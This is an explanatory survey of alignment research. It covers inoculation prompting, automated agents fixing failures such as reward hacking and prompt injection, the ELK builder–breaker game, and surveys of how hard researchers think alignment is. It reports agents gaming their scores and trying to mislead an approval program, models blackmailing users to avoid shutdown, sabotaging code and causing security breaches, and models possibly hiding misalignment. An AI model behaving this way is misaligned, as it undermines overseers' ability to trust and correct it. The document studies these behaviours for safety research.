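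With a different instruction, though, the persona came back only when the wording was very close to the original. Anthropic's training probably differs from these experiments in two ways, since it appears to have the model learn from its own answers and to include the model's written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found that each difference generally reduced the hidden misbehaviour but neither reliably eliminated it. They still think the technique may be worth using, as long as developers don't treat passing standard tests as proof that the problem is gone.

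In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) suggest an improvement to the original technique. They pick out a small group of training examples that they are confident contain no bad behaviour. They give these clean examples a variety of ordinary instructions and give all the others the instruction to misbehave. This directly trains the model to behave well unless it is asked to do otherwise. In their main test, only 5 per cent of the examples were clean, but the researchers repeated those examples enough to fill a quarter of the training. In all six of their experiments, the bad behaviour appeared in ordinary use less often than with the original technique.

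They also found that mistaking a bad example for a clean one when sorting the examples substantially increases the leakage, while the opposite mistake does little harm. So this version still needs somebody who can recognise the bad behaviour, at least in a few per cent of cases. A model trained this way will also still misbehave if a user asks it to. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced that risk by training models to misbehave only when the request includes a password.

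### Where simple methods have succeeded

Rewarding approval was one of the first ideas that critics rejected, but it is now a standard part of how companies train language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has helped to produce systems that summarise documents, answer questions and give general assistance, which are all tasks that are hard to specify in code. Someone who asks a current chatbot how to get his mother out of a burning building doesn't have to specify that he wants her to survive. This counts against the simple account in which every quick fix was abandoned after someone found a counterexample.

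The early stories are about systems that carry out ordinary requests disastrously, and today's language models handle such requests far better than those stories would lead us to expect. Inoculation prompting depends on the model's ability to understand what users want, since it works by changing the model's interpretation of what the user wants. It is a modest example of Loosemore's suggestion that designers could make use of a machine's understanding. These successes do not settle whether a much more capable system would care about what people want as well as understand it.

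Written rules have also come back, though they have little in common with Asimov's three laws. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, a long document in ordinary language about how they should behave and why. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, and rewards its models partly for answers that agree with it. These documents can be useful without a programmer defining "harm" in code, because the model already interprets the word roughly as people do.

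This deals with much of the old complaint about undefined terms, but it doesn't ensure that the model will do what the document says. In April 2025, the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, yet the updated GPT-4o was sycophantic because other parts of its training encouraged it. OpenAI concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough" and that it also needed strong tests.

Progress can be quick when there are good tests. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, describes an attempt to have AI agents fix alignment failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that already had public tests. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small language model, tried them and shared the results. Each attempt was limited to about half an hour on a single processor.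 The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate program rejected any method that made the retrained model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Each method's score was the geometric mean, over three to five tests, of the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60 per cent. This discourages exploiting one test while neglecting the others.

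| Failure | What the model was doing wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wanted | 96% |
| Deception | Saying things it had the information to know were false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the material it was reading | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with harmful requests that came in disguise | 67% |
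| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it did not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

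The percentages can't be used to rank the failures by difficulty, because Chen and colleagues used different tests for each one and several different models. But there is good evidence that the improvements were real. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a test that the agents had never seen. Most of the gains persisted in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, aiming at a single test did not produce improvements that carried over to other tests.

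The agents also beat proposals from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck.

A further experiment used a much more capable system, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours looking for training data that would reduce all ten failures together. Its best solution used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The experiment measured only these ten failures and did not test whether the improvement would survive a lot of further training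 on other tasks.

A monitoring program and a second review confirmed that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of those cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a lucky score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents built training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. The 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

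### Failures without a test

The August 2026 method needs a score that its agents can try to improve. Chen and colleagues say the agents have nothing to work on if a failure is new, or was too minor in earlier models for anyone to write a test for it. There are several reasons to think some of the most important failures will be of this kind.

Some failures may be too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks. A developer who runs 1,000 test tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the model then performs ten million tasks in use, it will fail this way about a thousand times. An automated researcher trying to fix the fault would have the same trouble, because nearly every version of the model would get a perfect score on the test.

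Other failures depend on circumstances that testers don't think of. For example, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no bad answers to a standard set of questions for detecting bad behaviour, but when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were bad. The researchers knew to ask about fishing because they had written the recipes, whereas someone testing a model trained on much of the internet would have to guess which topics to ask about.

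Long projects pose a different problem. The automated researchers could try hundreds of methods because each one took half an hour. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for several days, detecting it might take many runs of that length, and fixing it many more. The agent's ability to do the job would be much easier to measure, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would improve more slowly than capability.

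The hardest cases are those where people can't tell a good result from a bad one even when they look at it. If raters approve of a wrong answer, the test will reward it, and better optimisation will produce more convincing wrong answers. The robot hand raised the same problem, but in these cases nobody knows what would help raters as the white lines did. Chen and colleagues chose failures with objective tests partly to avoid this problem, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

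Researchers keep finding failures by looking for them directly. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed leading models in simulated high-stakes jobs. The year before, they had reported that models would sometimes blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. The new cases include models sabotaging code and assisting in fraud. Researchers can turn scenarios like these into tests, and then perhaps into training, so the set of failures they can measure grows.

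A developer may learn of a failure only after it has done damage. In 2026 Anthropic investigated real security breaches that its models had caused during evaluations of their hacking skills. It acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise deliberately broken so that it cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

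## Reports on newcomers: the same first ideas, and how long people take to move on

In 2026, Anthropic researchers set AI agents to work on alignment failures, testing an idea that newcomers had been suggesting for years. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth (2022), listed it first in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*. He was answering people who wanted funders to act like venture capitalists and pay almost anyone who wanted to try alignment research, since nobody can tell in advance who will succeed. That strategy works only if newcomers have different ideas, and in his experience they mostly don't.

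Wentworth guessed that about 75 per cent of newcomers from machine learning begin with some version of "train an AI to help with aligning AI". The helper might interpret another system's internal workings, point out problems in its plans or help people design a safe system. People who know fewer of the standard arguments tend to suggest training on human feedback or fixing problems as they appear. Those with a theoretical bent or a background in older kinds of AI tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour, or its cooperative version, on which the off-switch game is based. Wentworth himself began with one of these in about 2016. He thought people had started from even worse ideas before Yudkowsky wrote his essays for LessWrong.

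He also guessed that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to working on something plausibly useful, though philosophers seemed to him unusually quick. His own five years of work on related problems had shortened the process by three or four years, but he didn't think that alone made the work worthwhile. He expected slower progress from people who spent their time on the technical details of one approach and rarely argued with anyone who saw the problem differently.

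In the summer of 2022 Wentworth trained about a dozen people through MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. He thought that by the end the median participant was proposing projects about as good as those of a typical person three years further along.

Wentworth labelled all this "highly subjective and tentative personal impressions", and said that the five-year figure rested on very limited data. The three-year figure is probably the weakest. He judged the participants' projects after spending the summer teaching them what he considered a good project, so they would have scored well even if they had learned only his taste. The five-year figure leaves out people who give up before finishing, for example after two years.

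### The builder and the breaker

Wentworth thought people could move on much faster by actively looking for holes in their own plans. One of the methods he recommended comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the small organisation that Paul Christiano had founded that year. They describe their research as a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to train an AI, and a "breaker", who looks for a case in which it fails. Each round goes as follows:

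1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which is an imagined situation in which the method might fail.
3. The builder describes the system that the training is supposed to produce in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad system that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is implausible or contradicts itself. If the argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another case. If it fails, the builder has to find another method.

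The breaker doesn't have to show that the bad case is likely. But for the problem in this report, the AI's answer must be unambiguously wrong even though the AI has the information to get it right. This rules out arguments about borderline cases, which took up much of the mailing-list debates.

Their example is an imaginary vault containing a diamond. An AI controls the vault's many sensors and machines, which are too complicated for people to operate. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI carries out the actions that score best.

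Suppose one plan stops the robber and has a 90 per cent chance of ending with a diamond on the screen. Another lets the robber take the diamond but puts a picture of it in front of the camera, and has a 99 per cent chance. The AI chooses the second plan. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to install them, but they didn't want to depend on people always having more cameras than the AI could fool.

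Something in the predictor's calculations must have represented the picture in front of the lens, or it could not have predicted the picture on the screen. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting this information out of the system eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

The builder first proposes adding a "reporter" to the system, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The builder would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hopes that it will also answer truthfully when the scenes get complicated.

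The breaker's counterexample assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's has a single variable for where the diamond is. The builder wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into the person's. Training could instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

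If z is the predictor's internal state and x is the video and the actions, the direct translator's answer is some function T(z) and the human simulator's is H(x). In the training scenes people can see what happened, so

T(z) = H(x)

for every example, and the training gives no reason to prefer either. If people mislabel 5 scenes out of 1,000, it even favours the wrong one, because the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 995. Once the AI can fool people, the two reporters come apart. The simulator will answer that the diamond is safe whenever a person watching the video would think so.

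Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2006, when he argued that a set of labelled smiles fits more than one rule. The game adds a way to test whether a proposed fix deals with this problem.

The repair is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the human observers, and then supply the correct answers. For example, the camera's software might have a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives the wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

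The next counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer, who checks all one hundred weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, but it would still fail if the AI used a weakness nobody had thought of, such as a physical effect in the transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

The builder next proposes having AI assistants teach people about such effects. The breaker replies that ordinary training might discover them with far less computation than any process people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain its predictions. Christiano and colleagues counted this as a failure because they wanted a method that required few resources beyond those needed for an unsafe system. The builder then suggests that people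 adopt whichever new model of the world makes the best predictions, and the breaker points out that this model might contain nothing corresponding to a diamond.

A proposal that loses this game may still be useful. Christiano and colleagues required a method that works in the worst case because they feared that one that worked for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also thought that some of the simplest approaches would be part of any practical attempt. After describing all these failures, they saw no sign of an insurmountable obstacle and expected significant progress within a year.

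### A contest with 197 entries

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered the public prizes for ELK proposals. Entrants didn't have to solve the problem. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, any proposal that survived all the published counterexamples would earn at least $5,000, and an especially promising new idea could earn $50,000. ARC judged an early batch of 30 proposals from 25 people and gave eight of them a total of $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

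The contest received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize, and none won the top amount offered.

ARC grouped proposals that fail for the same reason into families, and the main families covered about 90 per cent of the entries. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much the entries would converge. The list of prizewinners also shows this convergence. It has 29 entries, slightly fewer than the number of prizes, and 16 of them are under a single heading.

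| Proposal | Winners listed | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the reporter when its answers are useful to another AI | 16 | It passes information to that AI in code, through its answers to questions that people can't check |
| Penalise the reporter for depending on too much of the predictor | 6 | It can take less information to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true |
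| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | 3 | A stronger predictor starts using a completely different method, and simulating people is the easiest way to extend the reporter |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 | The most efficient compression works by simulating what people would believe |
| Require similar internal states to produce similar answers | 1 | A small internal change, like adding the word "not", can stand for a large change in the world |
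| Use the reporter to alter the predictor's state, and check that the results make sense | 1 | The reporter detects the alteration and gives the answers that people would find plausible |

Two other families earned only honourable mentions. In one, people proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or the camera is showing a fake. But a reporter could earn this reward by varying its answers at random. In the other, many entrants proposed using AI assistants to help people label the data. ARC's report had already discussed this idea, which is close to the one at the top of Wentworth's list.

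This is the nearest thing to a count of how often people reach for the same solutions. It is better evidence than anyone's recollections, since ARC worked from the proposals themselves. But it doesn't count first reactions, because entrants had a long report to read, and its worked examples and hints about promising directions would have pushed them towards similar answers. ARC also grouped the proposals by how they failed, which can put quite different ideas in one family.

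Not all the entrants were beginners. The winners included Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, and Jacob Hilton, one of the three people who measured over-optimised reward models later that year. The contest supports Wentworth's claim that paying many people to work on the problem produces fewer different ideas than one might hope, but it gives less support to the suggestion that this is because they are new.

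### Fifteen-second answers and advice for beginners

Prominent people from other fields also propose quick fixes. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes one in *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* (2019). At a panel discussion in Brussels in 2017, he used instrumental convergence to explain how a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker replied, "The way to avoid this is: don't build such stupid systems!"

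Häggström replies that designers often don't know what they have built. He mentions a commercial program that diagnosed skin cancer as well as a professional dermatologist. Its developers presumably also meant to avoid building a stupid system, but it turned out to rely heavily on the purple marks that doctors draw beside growths they already suspect, and it did far worse without them.

The anecdote shows that a well-known intellectual could give such an answer in public, but it comes from Pinker's opponent, who adds that Pinker's body language made clear how silly he found the argument. Pinker was also speaking on a panel, so his answer may not reflect his best thinking. He may have been predicting that engineers who can see a danger won't build the machine that causes it. Christiano had said something similar about machines that maximise an explicit goal.

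By 2016 such answers were common enough that Arbital had an advice page called *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*. According to the page, newcomers very commonly offer one idea meant to solve the whole problem, such as a simple utility function, a guideline for everyone to follow or "a large diagram full of boxes". It says ironically that building a good machine intelligence must be very hard "since so many people solve it in the first 15 seconds". It repeats the psychologist Robyn Dawes's advice to discuss a problem as thoroughly as possible before discussing any answers. It also advises newcomers to work on one part of the problem or find a flaw in an existing proposal, and to state their ideas precisely enough that someone could refute them today rather than in twenty years.

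One reader found the page condescending, thought it would put off machine-learning researchers, and objected to the advice about working on one part of the problem. That advice is good only if the field has divided the problem up correctly. The reader imagined people who think AI safety means preventing robots from hitting, offending or robbing anyone. A visitor tells them that they need a better theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about things one could in principle work out by reasoning, and lays out a long agenda. They suggest that the visitor start with something smaller, like stopping robots from injuring people. The visitor represents MIRI, which worked on logical uncertainty, and the reader wanted its members to see how their own advice sounded to the people receiving it.

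Someone who had edited the page agreed that it needed rewriting, but asked what else to do about the "15-Second-Solvers", some of whom had high status. The exchange is better evidence of the experts' fatigue than of how many such people there were.

A 2022 list of seven traps for new alignment researchers leans the other way. It warns against reading all the literature before having any ideas, and against treating senior researchers' ways of dividing the problem as facts. Like Wentworth, it recommends proposing solutions to the whole problem and then trying to break them, because the exercise is useful even though the solutions will probably be bad. It also says that a newcomer can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year. Neither this figure nor Wentworth's five years comes from a measurement, but the two are compatible, because catching up with what others know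 is easier than adding to it.

### Whether the first ideas are bad

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that training AIs to help with alignment was not a crazy or bad idea at all. He said that nobody yet knew how to make any version of it work, but that each was a reasonable direction. He would tell a newcomer who suggested one that it was an entire research topic rather than a solution. Another reader, Nicholas Kross, said he had made this mistake himself.

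"Have an AI do it" is incomplete as a plan because it doesn't say how anyone will check the AI's work, but it has done well as a research topic since 2022. The leading AI companies have made it a main part of their plans. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher, though it disbanded the team a year later. By 2026, Anthropic's agents were making real progress on failures for which good tests existed. Human feedback and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, two other ideas on Wentworth's list, have also proved useful.

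However, the companies' choice is weaker evidence that the idea is sound than it looks. If three-quarters of people from machine learning think of this idea first, companies full of such people would probably adopt it whether or not it was sound.

A reader called moridinamael worried that people might be rejecting ideas because they weren't guaranteed to work, when they should reject only those guaranteed to fail. The field could then end up with many underdeveloped ideas, each abandoned after someone found one way it could fail.

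Wentworth answered that a new domain always contains surprises, so a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail in practice. In his view, a counterexample matters less than how many other failures it resembles, and newcomers often miss this when they argue that the one case isn't very likely. If a plan could fail in 50 independent ways, each with a probability of 5 per cent, the chance that at least one happens is 92 per cent.

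That calculation assumes that one failure would ruin the plan. When the simulated robot hand fooled its raters by blocking the camera's view, OpenAI noticed and changed the picture so they could judge depth. A plan with 50 such faults might succeed after 50 repairs. So the disagreement is partly about how many failures people can see and correct, which a counterexample alone can't settle.

Wentworth also thought that people overrate formal experiments and ignore the evidence they already have from similar cases. Quintin Pope disagreed. He thought it was very difficult to reason correctly about these questions even with experiments, and nearly impossible without them. He also thought the field dismissed potentially useful ideas too quickly, often for the wrong reasons. For example, he wrote that nobody had yet given a clear, mechanistic reason why the oldest proposal, rewarding an agent for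 making you smile, is bound to fail. He added that it was probably still a terrible idea.

Pope's complaint applies to the smiley-face dispute, which never settled what a real learning system would do. Wentworth replied that in such a young field, nobody was going to prove beyond doubt that an idea works or fails. He said most people should move on from an idea that looks unlikely to work, perhaps leaving one or two to look at it more closely.

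This makes sense for a researcher choosing how to spend the next few years, who should normally choose an idea they give a 10 per cent chance of working over one they give 2 per cent. For the whole field, it matters how good the estimates are and whether everyone has taken them from the same few people. If a hundred researchers all accept the same mistaken dismissal, almost nobody will work on the idea, and the one or two who do may not be enough to show that it works.

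Two other critics thought Wentworth's training could make this worse. The statistician Radford Neal imagined a newcomer proposing one idea after another while a more experienced person explained why each would fail. He thought this might lead to an idea nobody had tried, but that one of the explanations might be wrong, and the field needs somebody to notice. Neal thought the mistake would be easier to notice when reading the objection in a paper than when hearing it from a mentor. Jan Kulveit worried about the part of the programme in which participants learned to predict what Wentworth, and for one day Yudkowsky, would say about their plans. He had the impression that alignment research had on average suffered from too many people thinking in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms.

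Wentworth told Neal that he gave his trainees very little feedback on their ideas because he didn't want them to defer to him. He wanted them to practise on one another and learn to find the holes themselves. He told Kulveit that he had presented the exercise as building a model of him so that trainees would keep it separate from their own opinions. He had since disagreed with one participant several times and heard that the participant's "John model" had predicted this. Wentworth admitted that this was not quite direct evidence. It shows that at least one trainee could predict his opinion without sharing it, but Kulveit was worried that two people might disagree about the answer while taking the same questions for granted, which is harder to notice.

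### What happens to newcomers' views

Wentworth judged people's progress by the projects they chose, and suggested counting how often they switched projects as a rough measure of it. Neither measure shows whether they came to think the problem was harder. In one recent study, people answered questions about the danger before and after hearing the arguments, but they were members of the public and heard the arguments for only about an hour.

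*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

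Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the middle of each range to calculate averages. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent and the mean from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, with the largest changes among the people who knew least about the subject.

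| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing. The fall among experts comes from just two people, so it may well be chance. People who had heard only a little also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

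The answers from before the talk don't fit the idea that newcomers start out relaxed and grow more worried as they learn more, although this finding at first appears to. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much people had already heard and how high they put the risk when they arrived. If hearing more of the arguments reliably made people more worried, those who had heard a great deal should have started higher than those who had heard a little.

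The audience is a poor sample for testing that, since nearly everyone had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Anyone who had studied the arguments and decided they were wrong had little reason to come, and 93 per cent of the group agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The second survey came immediately after the talk, so it can't show whether the change lasted a month. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors. And a person can raise her estimate of the danger because she thinks companies are reckless, without changing her mind about how hard alignment is.

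Trainees would be better subjects, because they spend months on the problem. MATS has now trained more than 450 researchers, who were recently new to the field and could still be contacted. In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS said that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 were working directly on AI safety or security. That figure doesn't show how their views changed, since a person can stay in the field because the problem looks worse than she expected or because it looks more tractable. A programme could ask trainees on arrival how they would solve alignment and how hard they expect it to be, then ask them again several years later, including those who had left the field.

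## Surveys and stated estimates: has the field come to think the problem harder?

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) comes closest to such a follow-up. AI Impacts, an organisation that studies forecasts about AI, again contacted the machine-learning researchers who had answered its 2016 survey, but it reports only combined results for all respondents. The other evidence comes from individuals' published estimates and from surveys that question different people each time.

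Few of these surveys ask how hard alignment is. Most ask how likely a disaster is, or whether society should put more effort into preventing one, and the answers can move in the opposite direction from views of difficulty. Suppose a researcher thinks alignment will take 40,000 person-years of work, the field does 2,000 a year, and dangerous AI is ten years away. The work would take twenty years, so she expects a disaster. She then learns that it will take 60,000 person-years, but that the field has grown and now does 8,000 a year. She now thinks the problem is 50 per cent harder, but expects the field to solve it in seven and a half years, before dangerous AI arrives.

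### Stated views from 2010 to 2019

Yudkowsky had decided by 2004 that the problem was hard, but some people who knew his arguments well disagreed. Ben Goertzel, a designer of general AI systems, had been director of research at Yudkowsky's institute. In October 2010 he published an essay rejecting what he called its "Scary Idea", that building advanced AI without first proving the design safe would very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that the ethics of AI was an important problem, but he thought people would learn to understand it by building early systems and experimenting on them, much as Legg had argued in 2008.

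Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that controlling a superintelligent machine looked "quite difficult" and that people would probably get only one chance. Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made the subject look much more manageable. Christiano wrote it with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and three others, most of them at Google or OpenAI. They described five problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once, such as stopping a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase in its way. They thought people could discuss accidents usefully without bringing in extreme scenarios.

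The 2016 paper picked out five parts of the problem that people could work on. Solving all five might still leave a superintelligent machine out of control, so this was not a lower estimate of the difficulty.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a 2019 interview, Christiano estimated that AI misalignment would reduce the future's expected value by about 10 per cent, and that a really good effort might cut this loss to 5 per cent. An additional researcher who contributed a thousandth of that improvement would save one part in 20,000 of the future's expected value, which he considered worthwhile. He acknowledged that many people who cared about the risk would put it higher than 10 per cent.

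### Yudkowsky's list and Christiano's reply

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He set a very low standard for success, saying he would be satisfied if anyone could get a powerful AI to do one enormous, useful task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing a billion people.

His central argument is that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". They can experiment freely on weak systems, but a mistake with a system strong enough to kill everyone leaves nobody to learn from it. Methods that work on weak systems must therefore also work on strong, untested ones. Some problems, such as an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers, may not appear until the system is capable enough to succeed. Time is also limited, because he expected several other groups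 to be able to build an equally dangerous system within two years of the first.

Yudkowsky nevertheless thought that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He also thought they could solve the problem in a century if they had unlimited attempts. His pessimism is largely about having too little time and no second chance. Someone could accept his forecast of disaster and still think the solution will look simple.

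Christiano's reply the same month, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), starts with 19 points of agreement. He too thought there was a good chance that powerful AI would deliberately and permanently take control from humanity, and that no existing plan was likely to work without a lot of revision. His main disagreements, most of which he stated without argument, were these:

- People can learn a great deal from failures before the critical try, even if they can't afford to fail on that one.
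- Developers will keep training systems as they gradually improve, so no method has to carry over in one leap from a weak system to a very strong one.
- AI will speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.
- Checking a piece of research is usually much easier than producing it.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was confident that the problem was hard largely because of his own experience working on it. Christiano considered MIRI's failures weak evidence of difficulty, because society had put very little effort into alignment and MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields solve routinely. "We mostly don't know how hard the problem is," he wrote, though he thought it might well be very hard. He also expected companies to be able to sell useful AI without solving alignment, which he thought made it vastly harder to get institutions to act but didn't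 make the science much harder.

Four years later, *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argued that events had mostly favoured Christiano's picture of gradual progress. A method for aligning GPT-5.4, for example, has to carry over from roughly GPT-5.2, not GPT-3. Readers disagreed about how much this proved. One pointed out that Christiano had also made mistakes, including losing a bet with Yudkowsky about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another argued that Anthropic's methods for detecting misalignment work only if its models can't hide it, which was becoming less certain with each model. If models can hide misalignment, developers may miss mistakes that gradual progress would otherwise give them more chances to correct.

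### What machine-learning researchers think

AI Impacts has directly asked people outside the safety field how hard the problem is. In 2022 it contacted about 4,271 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and received 738 responses, a rate of 17 per cent. The following year it extended the survey to six conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

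Some respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument, which ends with the warning that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They were then asked whether this was an important problem and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable it was to work on today and how hard it was. The table compares the answers on hardness with those to separate questions about effort and disaster.

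| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is "much harder" than others in AI | 9% | 26% | 21% |
| Society should prioritise safety research more | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the share of survey respondents who called alignment much harder nearly tripled, and many more wanted extra safety research, but the median estimate of the probability of disaster did not change. This is the best evidence that people came to think the problem harder, and also evidence that they can change their minds about difficulty without changing their forecast.

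The shift seems to have stopped there. The combined share answering "harder" or "much harder" was 57 per cent in both 2022 and 2023. The fall in "much harder" may be due to chance, because each person saw only a random selection of the questions, and in 2022 two questions about extinction reached only 149 and 162 people. With 150 answers, chance could move a figure of 26 per cent by about seven points either way, but it could not easily explain a rise from 9 to 26.

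Respondents were also comparing alignment with other problems in AI. When those problems get easier, alignment becomes harder by comparison, even if it hasn't changed. The researchers also misjudged how long those other problems would last. In late 2023, their combined forecast was an even chance that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, within 27 years. Three years later, an unreleased Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

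Researchers can think the alignment problem hard and important without thinking it urgent. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, only a third of respondents thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI. By 2022 this had risen to 60 per cent, but those who called it less valuable still outnumbered those who called it more valuable. *Analyze transcripts*, a study of interviews with AI researchers, suggests one reason. The researchers were split on whether the argument for an alignment problem was valid, and some who disagreed with it expected normal AI development to solve the problem.

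People's concern may also depend on how well they know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78 per cent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments might make people worry, or worried people might be more likely to read them. Kestin and Soares found no link between familiarity and concern in their Harvard audience.

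The estimates of disaster also call for caution, because a narrower outcome received a higher estimate than the broader one that includes it. People who estimated the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power from any future advances in AI gave a median of 5 per cent. A different random group, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from humans failing to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. This happened in both 2022 and 2023, when the groups numbered 1,321 and 661, so the wording probably caused it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports a suspicion that funders who had backed campaigns about AI's existential risks may have influenced how the survey framed them. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that at least one survey should ask whether researchers take such risks seriously.

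### What safety researchers think

People who work on AI risk give much higher estimates, though hardly any survey asks them how hard the technical problem is. Rob Bensinger came fairly close in May 2021. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for either of two reasons:

1. Humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research.
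2. AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.
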